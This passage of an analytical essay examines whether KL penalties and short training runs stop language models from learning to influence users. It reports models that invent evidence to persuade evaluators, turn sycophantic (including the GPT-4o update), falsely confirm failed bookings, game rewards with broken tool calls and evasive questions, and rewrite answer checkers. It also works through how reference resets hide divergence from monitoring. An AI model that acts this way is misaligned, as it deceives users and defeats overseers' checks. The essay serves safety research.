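| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time, even though Wen and colleagues had already dismissed applicants who agreed blindly with the model's arguments. Error rates rose for 71 to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, and the programmers spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on those from before training.

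According to the evaluators' comments, both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, while the earlier model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, invented statistics persuaded an evaluator that a wrong answer was right. The trained model was also less likely to argue for one option and then the other. The trained programming model wrote less modular code with more complex control flow, and made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually look for. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

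When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and false acceptances rose much less. The models became misleading because the reward differed from the truth, not because of training itself.

The researchers used PPO through a public library, following what they call common practice, on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems. They don't report the KL weight, the divergence or the number of steps. Raising the acceptance of wrong answers by the amounts in the table takes at least 0.07 to 0.12 nats, but the real divergence must have been larger, since the style of whole answers changed. The result shows what an ordinary-looking run can do, but not how far the policy moved.

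### Regressional noise or influence on the evaluator

The milder reading is that these are the regressional effects that claim (b) allows. A rise in accepted errors does not by itself refute that claim. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If a developer keeps only the approved answers, 67% of them are correct, up from 50%, but every remaining wrong answer is one that somebody accepted. Selecting on honest but fallible judgement makes the remaining errors more convincing, even without any special tendency to mislead.

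Correctness can distinguish the two readings, because under regressional Goodhart it should still rise. The reading task is a poor test of this. The evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time before training, so their approval carried little information about the truth, and even purely regressional selection would have improved the answers only slightly. The programming task is a better test because the evaluators were right about 69% of the time before training, so selecting on judgements like theirs should have produced visibly better programs. But approval rose by 14 points while correctness hardly changed, and the code became harder to inspect. That looks more like influence on the evaluators, though the policy acted on what they could see, not on their beliefs or mood over time.

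The sycophancy results also depend on the prompt. Averaged over prompts, preference training changed sycophancy only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it, which is consistent with modest optimization doing modest harm. But on the 30 to 40% of misconception prompts where agreement scores higher, the replies become less accurate from the first step, so the harm isn't regressional. Claim (b) is therefore roughly true for the average user but false for users who hold certain mistaken beliefs.

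Training on users' thumbs-up clicks may produce more sycophancy than either set of experiments suggests. Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a rater might reward agreement: the rater may find it kind, or may hold the same mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as in products with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic policies than independent labelling, but they have not tested this.

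## Production training: recipes, run lengths and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most large open training recipes from 2025 and 2026 have no KL penalty, but they mainly cover tasks whose answers a program can check. Companies publish much less about how they train on human feedback, where the penalty matters more to users.

### Why recent recipes drop the penalty

Many of these recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the SFT model.

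ByteDance's *DAPO* removed the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to reason at length moves far anyway, so the restriction isn't needed. Mistral gives the same reason in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model, and adds that running a copy of the reference model takes too much computing power. Xiaomi writes in *MiMo* (2025) that removing the penalty released its model's full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI (December 2025), calls the removal common practice, and JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that large open systems have converged on it.

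Claim (a), that KL penalties and short runs keep the optimization distance small, is therefore mostly false for this kind of training. If Mistral is right that policies diverge substantially even with the penalty, the usual penalty weights were not keeping it small either.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to answer easy questions quickly, which the reference policy rarely does. It sets β_KL to zero because a KL penalty would discourage such rare behaviours. For the same reason, the penalty would help protect users from behaviours that are rare in the reference policy, such as false booking confirmations.

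GRPO has another restraint, called clipping. In the standard setting, once a token is 20% more probable than when the model wrote the answer, training stops pushing it further. Clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far, because each new batch of answers resets the starting point. The DAPO paper found that clipping held back rare tokens too much and raised the upper limit to 28%, and Mistral used between 26% and 28%. If every batch pushed an opening word to the limit, a word that started with a probability of one in a thousand would pass 50% after 26 batches at the 28% limit, compared with 35 at 20%.

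Some evidence suggests that removing the penalty has side effects. *APO* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, found that the model trained without the penalty did better on a mathematics benchmark at most points in training but consistently worse on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting. Mistral, by contrast, found that its training preserved or improved image understanding and instruction following. Neither comparison shows whether a model keeps what it learned earlier about being honest with users.

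Some recipes still include the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a frozen reference policy and a KL weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists two more, including one that Moonshot AI used for its Kimi models.

### Checkable answers and human judgements

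DAPO's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The team chose this rule because policies tend to exploit reward models. A program assigns the reward by comparing two numbers, so a policy cannot raise it by influencing anyone.

According to *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the KL penalty is critical when training on human feedback because a reward model is reliable only near its training data. Training on checkable answers uses no reward model, so the penalty may only slow learning. By this argument, developers who train on thumbs-up clicks should keep the penalty, even though it does not correct users' mistaken approval.

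*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusual detail about run lengths. DeepSeek may train for thousands of steps on reasoning tasks. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, it relies on human-annotated examples and deliberately limits reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps, because a policy is more likely to find ways to exploit a reward model as training continues.

Hundreds of steps can still change a model substantially. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training mixed reasoning problems with general requests, and two reward models scored its answers to the general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. During that stage, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks of user preference. Much of this gain may be real improvement. But in Williams and colleagues' experiments, an assistant trained with simulated users learned to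 lie within a few dozen updates, so a run of hundreds of steps gives a model ample time to learn to influence users, although steps in the two setups are not equivalent.

Some training runs mix tasks such as mathematics with general requests, which made up 66,000 of the roughly 146,000 prompts in DeepSeek's data. In a mixed run, a developer who drops the KL penalty to help the model learn mathematics also drops it for conversations, unless the code treats them separately.

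GRPO can also weaken the KL penalty, because its standard form divides each answer's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 replies to a failed booking, and users would rate the one false confirmation 5.1 and the 15 honest reports 5.0. The false confirmation gets an advantage of 3.9, and would get the same advantage if users rated it 10. A reward gap much smaller than β_KL should have little effect, but the division removes information about the gap's size. Real ratings also vary for other reasons, which reduces the distortion. The Olmo 3 and Mellum2 recipes omit the division, but they omit the KL penalty too.

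Training on checkable rewards can still change how a model treats users. The Olmo 3 team reports that removing the KL penalty did not lead to over-optimization. But the Olmo 3 model that Yang and colleagues tested sided with users' opinions more often after its final stage of reinforcement learning than before. If that model followed the published recipe, this stage had no KL penalty. Nobody appears to have tested whether a penalty would have prevented the increase.

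### Resetting the reference during a run

DeepSeek keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the latest policy from training. The company explains that a policy can diverge significantly from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

A reset removes the limit on total distance. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective before each reset. The first stretch of training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β_KL), up to normalization, and the second stretch multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k stretches,

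$$\pi_k(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y|x)\; e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta_{KL}}$$

If the KL reference is reset to the current policy after each of k training stretches, and each stretch reaches the optimum for the same reward, the final policy is the one a fixed reference would give with a penalty weight of β_KL/k. Ten stretches with a weight of 1 are then equivalent to one run with a weight of 0.1.

In the booking example, suppose the reference policy falsely confirms a failed booking one time in a thousand, and a false confirmation earns exactly β_KL more reward than an honest report. With a fixed reference, the share of false confirmations would settle at 0.27%, however long training continued. With resets it keeps growing:

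| Stretches of training | Share of false confirmations | KL divergence from the latest reference (nats) | KL divergence from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 | 6.4 |

A developer who monitored only the divergence from the latest reference would never see more than about 0.12 nats. Real runs stop short of the exact optimum between resets, so the same growth would take more stretches of training, but nothing in the method stops it.

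*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) takes this to its limit in its GRPO baseline, which penalizes divergence from the snapshot of the policy that wrote the current batch of answers. The researchers chose this snapshot because they trained models from scratch and had no separate reference. Without the penalty, the baseline's error increased during training when the reward came only at the end of an episode. A penalty of this kind therefore keeps training stable but does not guarantee that the policy stays near its starting point.

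### When each release becomes the next reference

Successive product releases can have the same effect as resetting the reference policy. If a company trains an assistant on its users' ratings, releases it, collects ratings of the new version and trains again from there, each release serves as the reference policy for the next.

The raters also change. Users who disliked the previous version may have left, so the remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who like its manner. That version may also have changed the beliefs of those who stayed, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories. An honest reply could then get a lower rating than it would have at the start.

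A company can pass learned behaviour from one model to the next without training the same model further. DeepSeek produced about 600,000 of the example answers for its later supervised training by sampling from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It kept only the correct answers. The penalty in the final stage therefore measured distance from a reference that already reflected earlier reinforcement learning. OpenAI says its post-training starts from a pretrained base model but uses example answers from people or existing models. Flattery could therefore pass into the next reference policy by the route that Yang and colleagues could not rule out.

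DeepSeek-R1 also shows how a reference policy can acquire an appealing style before any reinforcement learning on ratings. DeepSeek had people and models rewrite examples of reasoning in a conversational, first-person style because users find it more engaging. The company acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A KL penalty toward such a reference would help preserve the style.

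### Choosing replies for engagement at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how a mild form of optimization for engagement affected real users in a chatbot company's experiments on its app, Chai. People use the app to talk with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels.

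The company trained a small reward model on user behaviour, had the chatbot draw four replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest score. It did not update the chatbot with reinforcement learning. Best-of-4 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats per reply, though this can add up to nearly 13 nats over a 20-reply conversation.

In one experiment, reward models learned to predict whether the conversation would continue, whether the user would refrain from asking for a different reply (a "retry"), or both. Each version served its own group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a group that had no reward model:

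| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are large effects for such a small change to the policy. The margin of error for retention is about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to improve retention, so a developer who optimized for session length would have missed much of what makes users return.

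Optimizing harder increased the effect. Sampling 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. Performance also improved by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reward model's training data, up to 24 million rows. The company stayed at four replies because of cost and speed, not overoptimization. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

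Star ratings were much less useful than user behaviour. Users gave 84.3% of rated messages the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

Irvine and colleagues treat longer conversations and higher retention as evidence of a better product. They did not measure whether the extra time was good for users, so the results could reflect either a more entertaining chatbot or one that exploits loneliness. The manuscript also has placeholders where some numbers should be. Still, less than two thirds of a nat per reply was enough to change how long real people kept using an app, which is relevant to claim (b). Whatever such a signal rewards, good or bad, can therefore affect users well within any ordinary KL budget.

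### Reinforcement learning on live users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, has published two accounts of reinforcement learning on signals from its customers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), published in September, describes training for the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25 and showing no suggestion scores 0, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

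The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions was therefore nearly unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came mostly from showing fewer unwanted ones. Cursor wanted this result, but it also shows that a policy can raise its approval rate by making suggestions only when they are more likely to be accepted.

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

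Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which the model learned to game the reward:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it earned no penalty for code it did not write. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the company noticed the trend and changed the reward.

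Asking a question is ordinary behaviour that any KL penalty would permit, like the remark about New York's weather in the simulated booking experiments. Cursor found the problem because it tracked how often the model edited code, a measure separate from the reward.

Cursor's team argues that cheating is harder with real users than in simulations, because people who are trying to get work done complain when a model fails them. That is plausible for code, because users can see whether it runs. It is much less reassuring for the failed booking, which the user discovers only at the airport, or for advice whose effects take months to appear. The reported exploits also involved how Cursor processed its data, not misleading anyone, and the company did not report checking whether users' beliefs had changed.

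Neither post mentions a KL penalty or a fixed reference, and at one update every five hours, small changes could add up. Suppose each update moved the policy by 0.01 nats, a distance d of 0.1. If a steady bias in users' reactions pushed every update in the same direction, then after a week of about 34 updates the policy would have moved a distance of 3.4, which is more than 11 nats. If the updates were driven by noise and pointed in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.34 nats.

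### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

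In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer post on 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

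This account does not require the model to have moved unusually far. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a user's false belief 0.6 points below correcting it, while the click signal scores agreeing 1 point above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the click signal has the rest, agreeing scores 0.28 points lower overall, and training makes the model less sycophantic. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, agreeing scores 0.04 points higher, and training makes the model more sycophantic from the first step. The reward weights determine the direction of the change, while a KL penalty affects its size.

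However, a gain of 0.04 points would have little effect under a strong KL penalty. Users and OpenAI noticed the change within days, so either the reward gap was larger or the company optimized hard enough to amplify a small one. Outsiders cannot tell which from the posts.

Thumbs-up data probably played some part, but exactly how is unclear. In its first post, OpenAI described clicks as something it already used to teach its models, while in its second it described an additional reward signal that this update introduced. The update may have changed how much the clicks counted or how the training used them. OpenAI also says that users' stored memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Williams and colleagues' simulated assistants learned to target gameable users when notes about earlier sessions identified them. That gives some reason to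 suspect the combination of memory and click rewards, but OpenAI did not report any targeting.

OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because they resembled the reward. In small live tests, the company looked at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Its other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. It has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with model behaviour as reasons to block a launch and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

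OpenAI did not disclose whether it used a KL penalty, how many steps it trained for, how it weighted the reward signals or how far the new model was from the previous one. It also did not publish rates of sycophancy before and after the update. Laboratories rarely report KL distances, even for models whose recipes they describe in detail.

The episode is therefore good evidence that production training on user reactions can make a widely used assistant noticeably worse for its users, but weak evidence about the cause. The cause could have been a very short run with badly weighted rewards, a long run with no penalty, or an interaction between memory and the new data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To separate these possibilities, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the click signal, and again with a tighter KL penalty, and neither post reports such a run.

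## How much optimization influence strategies would need

Nobody appears to have measured how far training must move an assistant before an influence strategy becomes dominant, but the results so far allow a rough estimate. A strategy counts as dominant here when it appears in more than half of the conversations where it would raise the user's rating. For a false booking confirmation, these are the conversations with a failed booking. For encouragement to start drinking again, they are conversations with gameable users. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a similar threshold for models that cheat on programming tasks, dating the onset of cheating to the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat.

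The estimate has three inputs:

- the base rate p of the strategy in those conversations
- its reward advantage Δ over other replies, in units of the penalty weight β_KL
- the KL divergence that training spends on the strategy

Under a penalty, the strategy can become dominant only if Δ/β_KL exceeds roughly ln(1/p) and training runs long enough to reach the required KL divergence. Without a penalty, any positive advantage is enough, provided training runs that long. The table applies the KL formula given earlier to four base rates. The sample in the last column includes only conversations where the strategy increases reward.

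| Base rate p | Kind of influence | KL to reach half of replies (nats) | KL to use it always (nats) | Expected appearances in 100,000 sampled conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Flattery | 0.5 | 2.3 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Leaving out bad news | 2.8 | 6.9 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | Manipulation tailored to the user | 6.2 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | A plan over many turns | 13.1 | 27.6 | practically none |

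### Which base rates rest on measurement

Only the top of the table has much data behind it, and those data suggest that 1 in 10 is too low. After supervised fine-tuning, the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user's opinion 80 to 92% of the time and flattered users in 75 to 84% of personal-advice tests. By the definition above, flattery was dominant in these models before any reinforcement learning, so it needed zero nats. The first row fits only an assistant whose developers have already trained most of the flattery out.

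The closest figure for leaving out bad news is the 4% of runs in which Park's aligned Llama model kept quiet about a mistake. At that rate, always doing so would take a KL divergence of 3.2 nats, but the test was artificial, so the rate of 1 in 1,000 remains a guess. The rate also depends on what counts as an omission. In the booking experiments, Williams and colleagues saw assistants learn to carry on as if the tool call had never happened, for instance by asking the customer for more details. Such a reply contains no false statement, and the reference policy probably produces it far more often than a lie.

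The rate for tailored manipulation is also a guess, but two simpler behaviours give a sense of scale. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, discussed below, observed a known exploit about once in 15,000 answers, and the silent teacher of Cohen and colleagues suggests a base rate of very roughly 1 in 22,000. Both behaviours are formulaic. Manipulation that fits one person's weaknesses should be rarer because more things have to go right, but nobody knows how much rarer.

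A base rate like the last row's one in a trillion could come from a plan that needs ten separate moves, each of which the reference policy makes 1 time in 16. If the moves are independent, the base rate of the whole plan is 1 in 16¹⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. But moves in a conversation are seldom independent. If the policy makes each of the remaining eight moves half the time once it has made the first two, the base rate rises to 1 in 65,536. Always following the plan then requires a KL divergence of 11.1 nats, compared with 27.6 nats at a base rate of one in a trillion.

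Developers could replace some of these guesses with measurements. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates, for each query, the probability that a model responds with a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the paper can forecast rare behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than it tested. The highest probabilities matter here because the tilting formula applies to each conversation separately, and a behaviour becomes dominant first in the conversations where its base rate is highest. A method with that range might settle the third row but would not reach the fourth.

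### Comparison with the KL that training spends

Published runs have reached KL divergences large enough to produce most of the behaviours in the table. Stiennon and colleagues' largest summarization policy was 14 nats from its reference on a single short text, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain or to bring a one-in-a-trillion behaviour to half of replies. Bai and colleagues' chat assistants stayed below 100 nats, a limit high enough to allow every behaviour in the table. The 10 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed for a whole conversation would be enough to make the behaviours in the first two rows certain and to raise the probability of the third above one half.

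Stopping where the gold reward peaks doesn't help much either. Aouad and colleagues looked for that peak by choosing from up to 8,192 sampled answers, which corresponds to a divergence of up to 8.0 nats. Their theorem also limits how much KL a given amount of preference data can put to use. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 100,000 comparisons could support at most ln(200,001) nats, or 12.2. That is less than a model would need to always use tailored manipulation, but about twice what it would need to use it half the time. With 250,000 comparisons the limit reaches 13.1 nats, enough in principle to make even the many-turn plan as likely as not.

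These comparisons are loose because KL also counts changes to the text that don't affect the reward, as Gao and colleagues point out, and reinforcement learning seems to make many of them. Suppose nine tenths of Stiennon and colleagues' 14 nats went into wording and style. The remaining 1.4 nats could make only flattery dominant, raising it from 10% to at most 81% of replies. Omission of bad news could rise from 0.1% to at most 29%, tailored manipulation to at most 13%, and the many-turn plan to at most 6%.

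Published distances can also mislead in the opposite direction, because they are averages over all prompts. If 2% of users are gameable, always using the one-in-a-trillion plan on them adds only 0.55 nats to the average. Best-of-4 sampling, which Chai used to choose replies, has a divergence of up to 0.64 nats, but in practice it could never produce that plan, because it makes no reply more than four times as likely as before. It could raise flattery with a base rate of 10% to at most 34% of replies. So the size of a published distance doesn't by itself show whether training had enough KL left over for influence.

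In the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a run would need only twice as many steps to reach 27.6 nats as to reach 6.9, although the behaviour that requires 27.6 nats is a billion times rarer to begin with.

### Behaviour that never appears in training

The KL costs in the table differ by a factor of 12 from top to bottom, while the expected number of appearances differs by a factor of 100 billion. Training can reinforce only strategies the model has sampled. If a strategy appears with probability p per conversation, a run needs about 0.69/p conversations where the strategy would be rewarded to have an even chance of sampling it at least once. This comes to 7 conversations for flattery, about 700 for leaving out bad news, about 700,000 for tailored manipulation and about 700 billion for the plan. If only 2% of users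 are gameable, a strategy that works only on them needs 50 times as many conversations in total.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a nearly clean test of this limit. A policy was trained against a language model that judged its answers, with no KL penalty to hold it back. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 76,800 answers. An exploit counted as established once the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. One run used a judge meant as a positive control and started from a policy that had not been seeded with exploits. The policy produced the exploit 5 times in the 76,800 answers, which was not enough for it to become established at the low learning rate used.

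Supervised training on example answers can remove the protection of a KL penalty and a short run before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles in which they could edit the files that checked their answers. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The 7-billion version cheated only after supervised training on examples of cheating, and its cheating rate then peaked at about 96%. The examples also determined the method. The 7-billion model always rewrote the checking function to accept everything, while the 3-billion model changed the target number to match an answer it could reach. An assistant could similarly learn influence strategies from example replies that gloss over a failed tool call, even if these were a small part of its supervised data.

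Deng and colleagues compared 16 to 64 answers per prompt on programming problems and found that sampling more answers made cheating start earlier, as one would expect if sampling is a real constraint.

### How a gradual path gets around the sampling limit

KL penalties and short training runs protect users only if training has to find the full strategy by chance. Influence usually comes in degrees, and reinforcing the mild ones can make the stronger ones more likely. Replies to a failed booking can range from cheerful to vaguely reassuring, to leaving out the error, to implying success, to falsely claiming it, and users may rate each a little higher than the one before.

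Suppose the reference policy falsely confirms one failed booking in a million. Training runs in rounds of 10,000 failed bookings, and each round multiplies the odds of a false confirmation by ten:

| Rounds completed | Share of false confirmations | False confirmations expected in the next round | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0004 |
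| 4 | 1% | 99 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 9% | 909 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 50% | 5,000 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 91% | 9,091 | 12.3 |

The first two rounds have a 90% chance of containing no false confirmations. From the fourth round on, false confirmations are common enough for training to reinforce them directly, and they become dominant in the seventh. If the policy had not changed, 60,000 conversations would have had only a 6% chance of containing at least one. No round moves the policy more than 0.55 nats from the previous round's policy.

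The tenfold factor is an assumption, but a simple model gives factors of that size. In the model, reassurance varies from reply to reply along a bell curve, and the one reply in a million that is at least 4.75 standard deviations above average is an outright lie. Training copies the best-rated sixteenth of replies, as in the simulated-user experiments. If ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with reassurance, the selected replies are about one standard deviation more reassuring than average. Shifting the whole curve by that much makes lies about 80 times as common, although the sample contained none. After five rounds, lies make up 57% of replies.

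This route requires more KL than a direct one. Moving the average by 4.75 standard deviations takes 4.75²/2, or 11.3 nats, while raising the frequency of lies alone to one half takes 6.2 nats. A penalty toward a fixed reference therefore limits the gradual path more than the direct one. This protection disappears if the developer keeps resetting the reference.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the same kind of growth in a small mathematical model of a policy whose verifier accepts some wrong answers. The share of hacked answers p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so log-odds are the natural measure of progress. In one experiment, learning from correct answers worked against hacking, but the reward for hacked answers had a larger effect and their share kept growing. If a behaviour starts in one in a million replies and its log-odds rise steadily, it stays below 1% of replies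 for two thirds of the time it takes to reach half. A developer who monitors only its frequency would see little until late in the run.

Signs of an influence strategy may appear before a model uses it often. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses direct probes to score how far a model has internalized a flawed reward. Among checkpoints that still hacked rarely, those with higher scores went on to hack sooner and more often, and the score rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did. Similarly, a base rate measured from ordinary outputs can make a model look further from an influence strategy than it is.

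### Checking the estimate against experiments

The simulated-user results fit the estimate but are only a weak test of it. By the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-million behaviour needs five rounds of copying the top sixteenth of conversations to take over completely. If harmful replies took over within five rounds, their base rate was probably at least one in a million. But Williams and colleagues say only that the starting model was almost entirely unproblematic, which is consistent with many base rates. The sampling limit makes a rate as low as one in a million very unlikely unless training reached the harmful replies through milder ones, which the filtered runs show is possible.

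The reason the judge experiment differed, with no takeoff in 76,800 samples, is less obvious. One likely explanation is the form of the reward. The simulated users' scores were averages over ratings from 1 to 10, so a slightly more pleasing reply earned a slightly higher reward. An exploit that either fools a judge or fails has fewer intermediate steps to reinforce. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 20, but the two training methods are too different for that number to mean much by itself. If the form of the reward is the main explanation, thumbs-up clicks fall between the two cases. Each click is all or nothing, but the probability of a click rises smoothly as replies become more pleasing.

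The estimate at the bottom of the table predicts that plans spanning many turns stay rare in short runs. In the simulations, training on conversations of up to 10 turns did not lead to significantly more harmful behaviour than training on one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, which may be right. But a stable method trained on as few conversations should also have failed to find a plan that needs ten independent moves, so the result can't distinguish the effect of instability from the effect of too few conversations.

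Studies with human raters cover only behaviours that were already common before training. The increases in accepted errors and in sycophancy that Wen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured require a minimum KL divergence of about 0.12 nats or less, which agrees with the estimate that influence close to the reference policy needs little optimization. The estimate also assumes that the strategy earns more reward than the alternatives. Agreeing with a false belief did so on only 30 to 40% of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. No study with human raters has started from a behaviour as rare as one in a thousand and tracked it during training.

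### Which input matters most

The central case has p = 0.001, a reward advantage of 8 β_KL and 4 nats used on the strategy. The strategy's share can then be no higher than its share at the penalized optimum or the largest share that 4 nats allow, whichever is lower. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the central case | Share at the penalized optimum | Share that the KL allows | Lower of the two |
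|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 67% | 67% |
| Base rate ten times lower | 23% | 51% | 23% |
| Base rate ten times higher | 97% | 93% | 93% |
| β_KL doubled | 5% | 67% | 5% |
| β_KL halved | nearly 100% | 67% | 67% |
| KL spent halved | 75% | 39% | 39% |
| KL spent doubled | 75% | 100% | 75% |

Doubling the penalty weight reduces use of a strategy more than making the strategy ten times rarer does, because the base rate enters through its logarithm while the penalty weight divides the reward advantage. Published weights also vary widely. The preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues measured is worth about 0.24 points of reward. Dividing this by a β_KL of 0.35, the highest weight in Stiennon and colleagues' list, gives 0.7 units, too little for any row of the first table. A weight of 0.05 gives 4.8, enough only for flattery, and Bai and colleagues' 0.001 gives 240, far more than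 the many-turn plan requires. These figures are approximate because reward scales differ between models, but the 350-fold range in the weight matters more than any plausible error in the scale.

With a KL weight of 0.001 or lower, the penalty no longer determines whether a model learns an influence strategy. The outcome depends on the length of the run and on sampling. The strategy's base rate p then matters most, because the number of times it appears in training is proportional to p rather than to its logarithm. The relevant base rate is that of the mildest version that already raises ratings. If a manipulative reply has a base rate of one in a million and no milder version raises ratings, the model is unlikely to learn it. If one reply in a hundred is a milder version that users like slightly better, little prevents the model from learning the manipulative one.

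Estimating how many training steps this would take is harder. Deng and colleagues ran 325 training runs with 33 recipes on coding problems, using Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Models that cheated more often at the start sometimes took much longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the training problems. Putting easy problems before hard ones made cheating worse. Even repeated runs of one recipe varied, and the median onset of cheating in five real runs differed from the median in five others by 24% on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by 11%. Using it, they found an ordering of the same problems that let training continue 96.6% longer before cheating took over.

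Cheating on a programming test differs from influencing a person, and nobody has fitted such a simulator to conversations. A developer could do so by training on simulated users in a few small runs and recording how the share of each kind of reply changes at each step. Those measurements would replace this estimate's roughest assumption, which is how much each round of training multiplies a behaviour.
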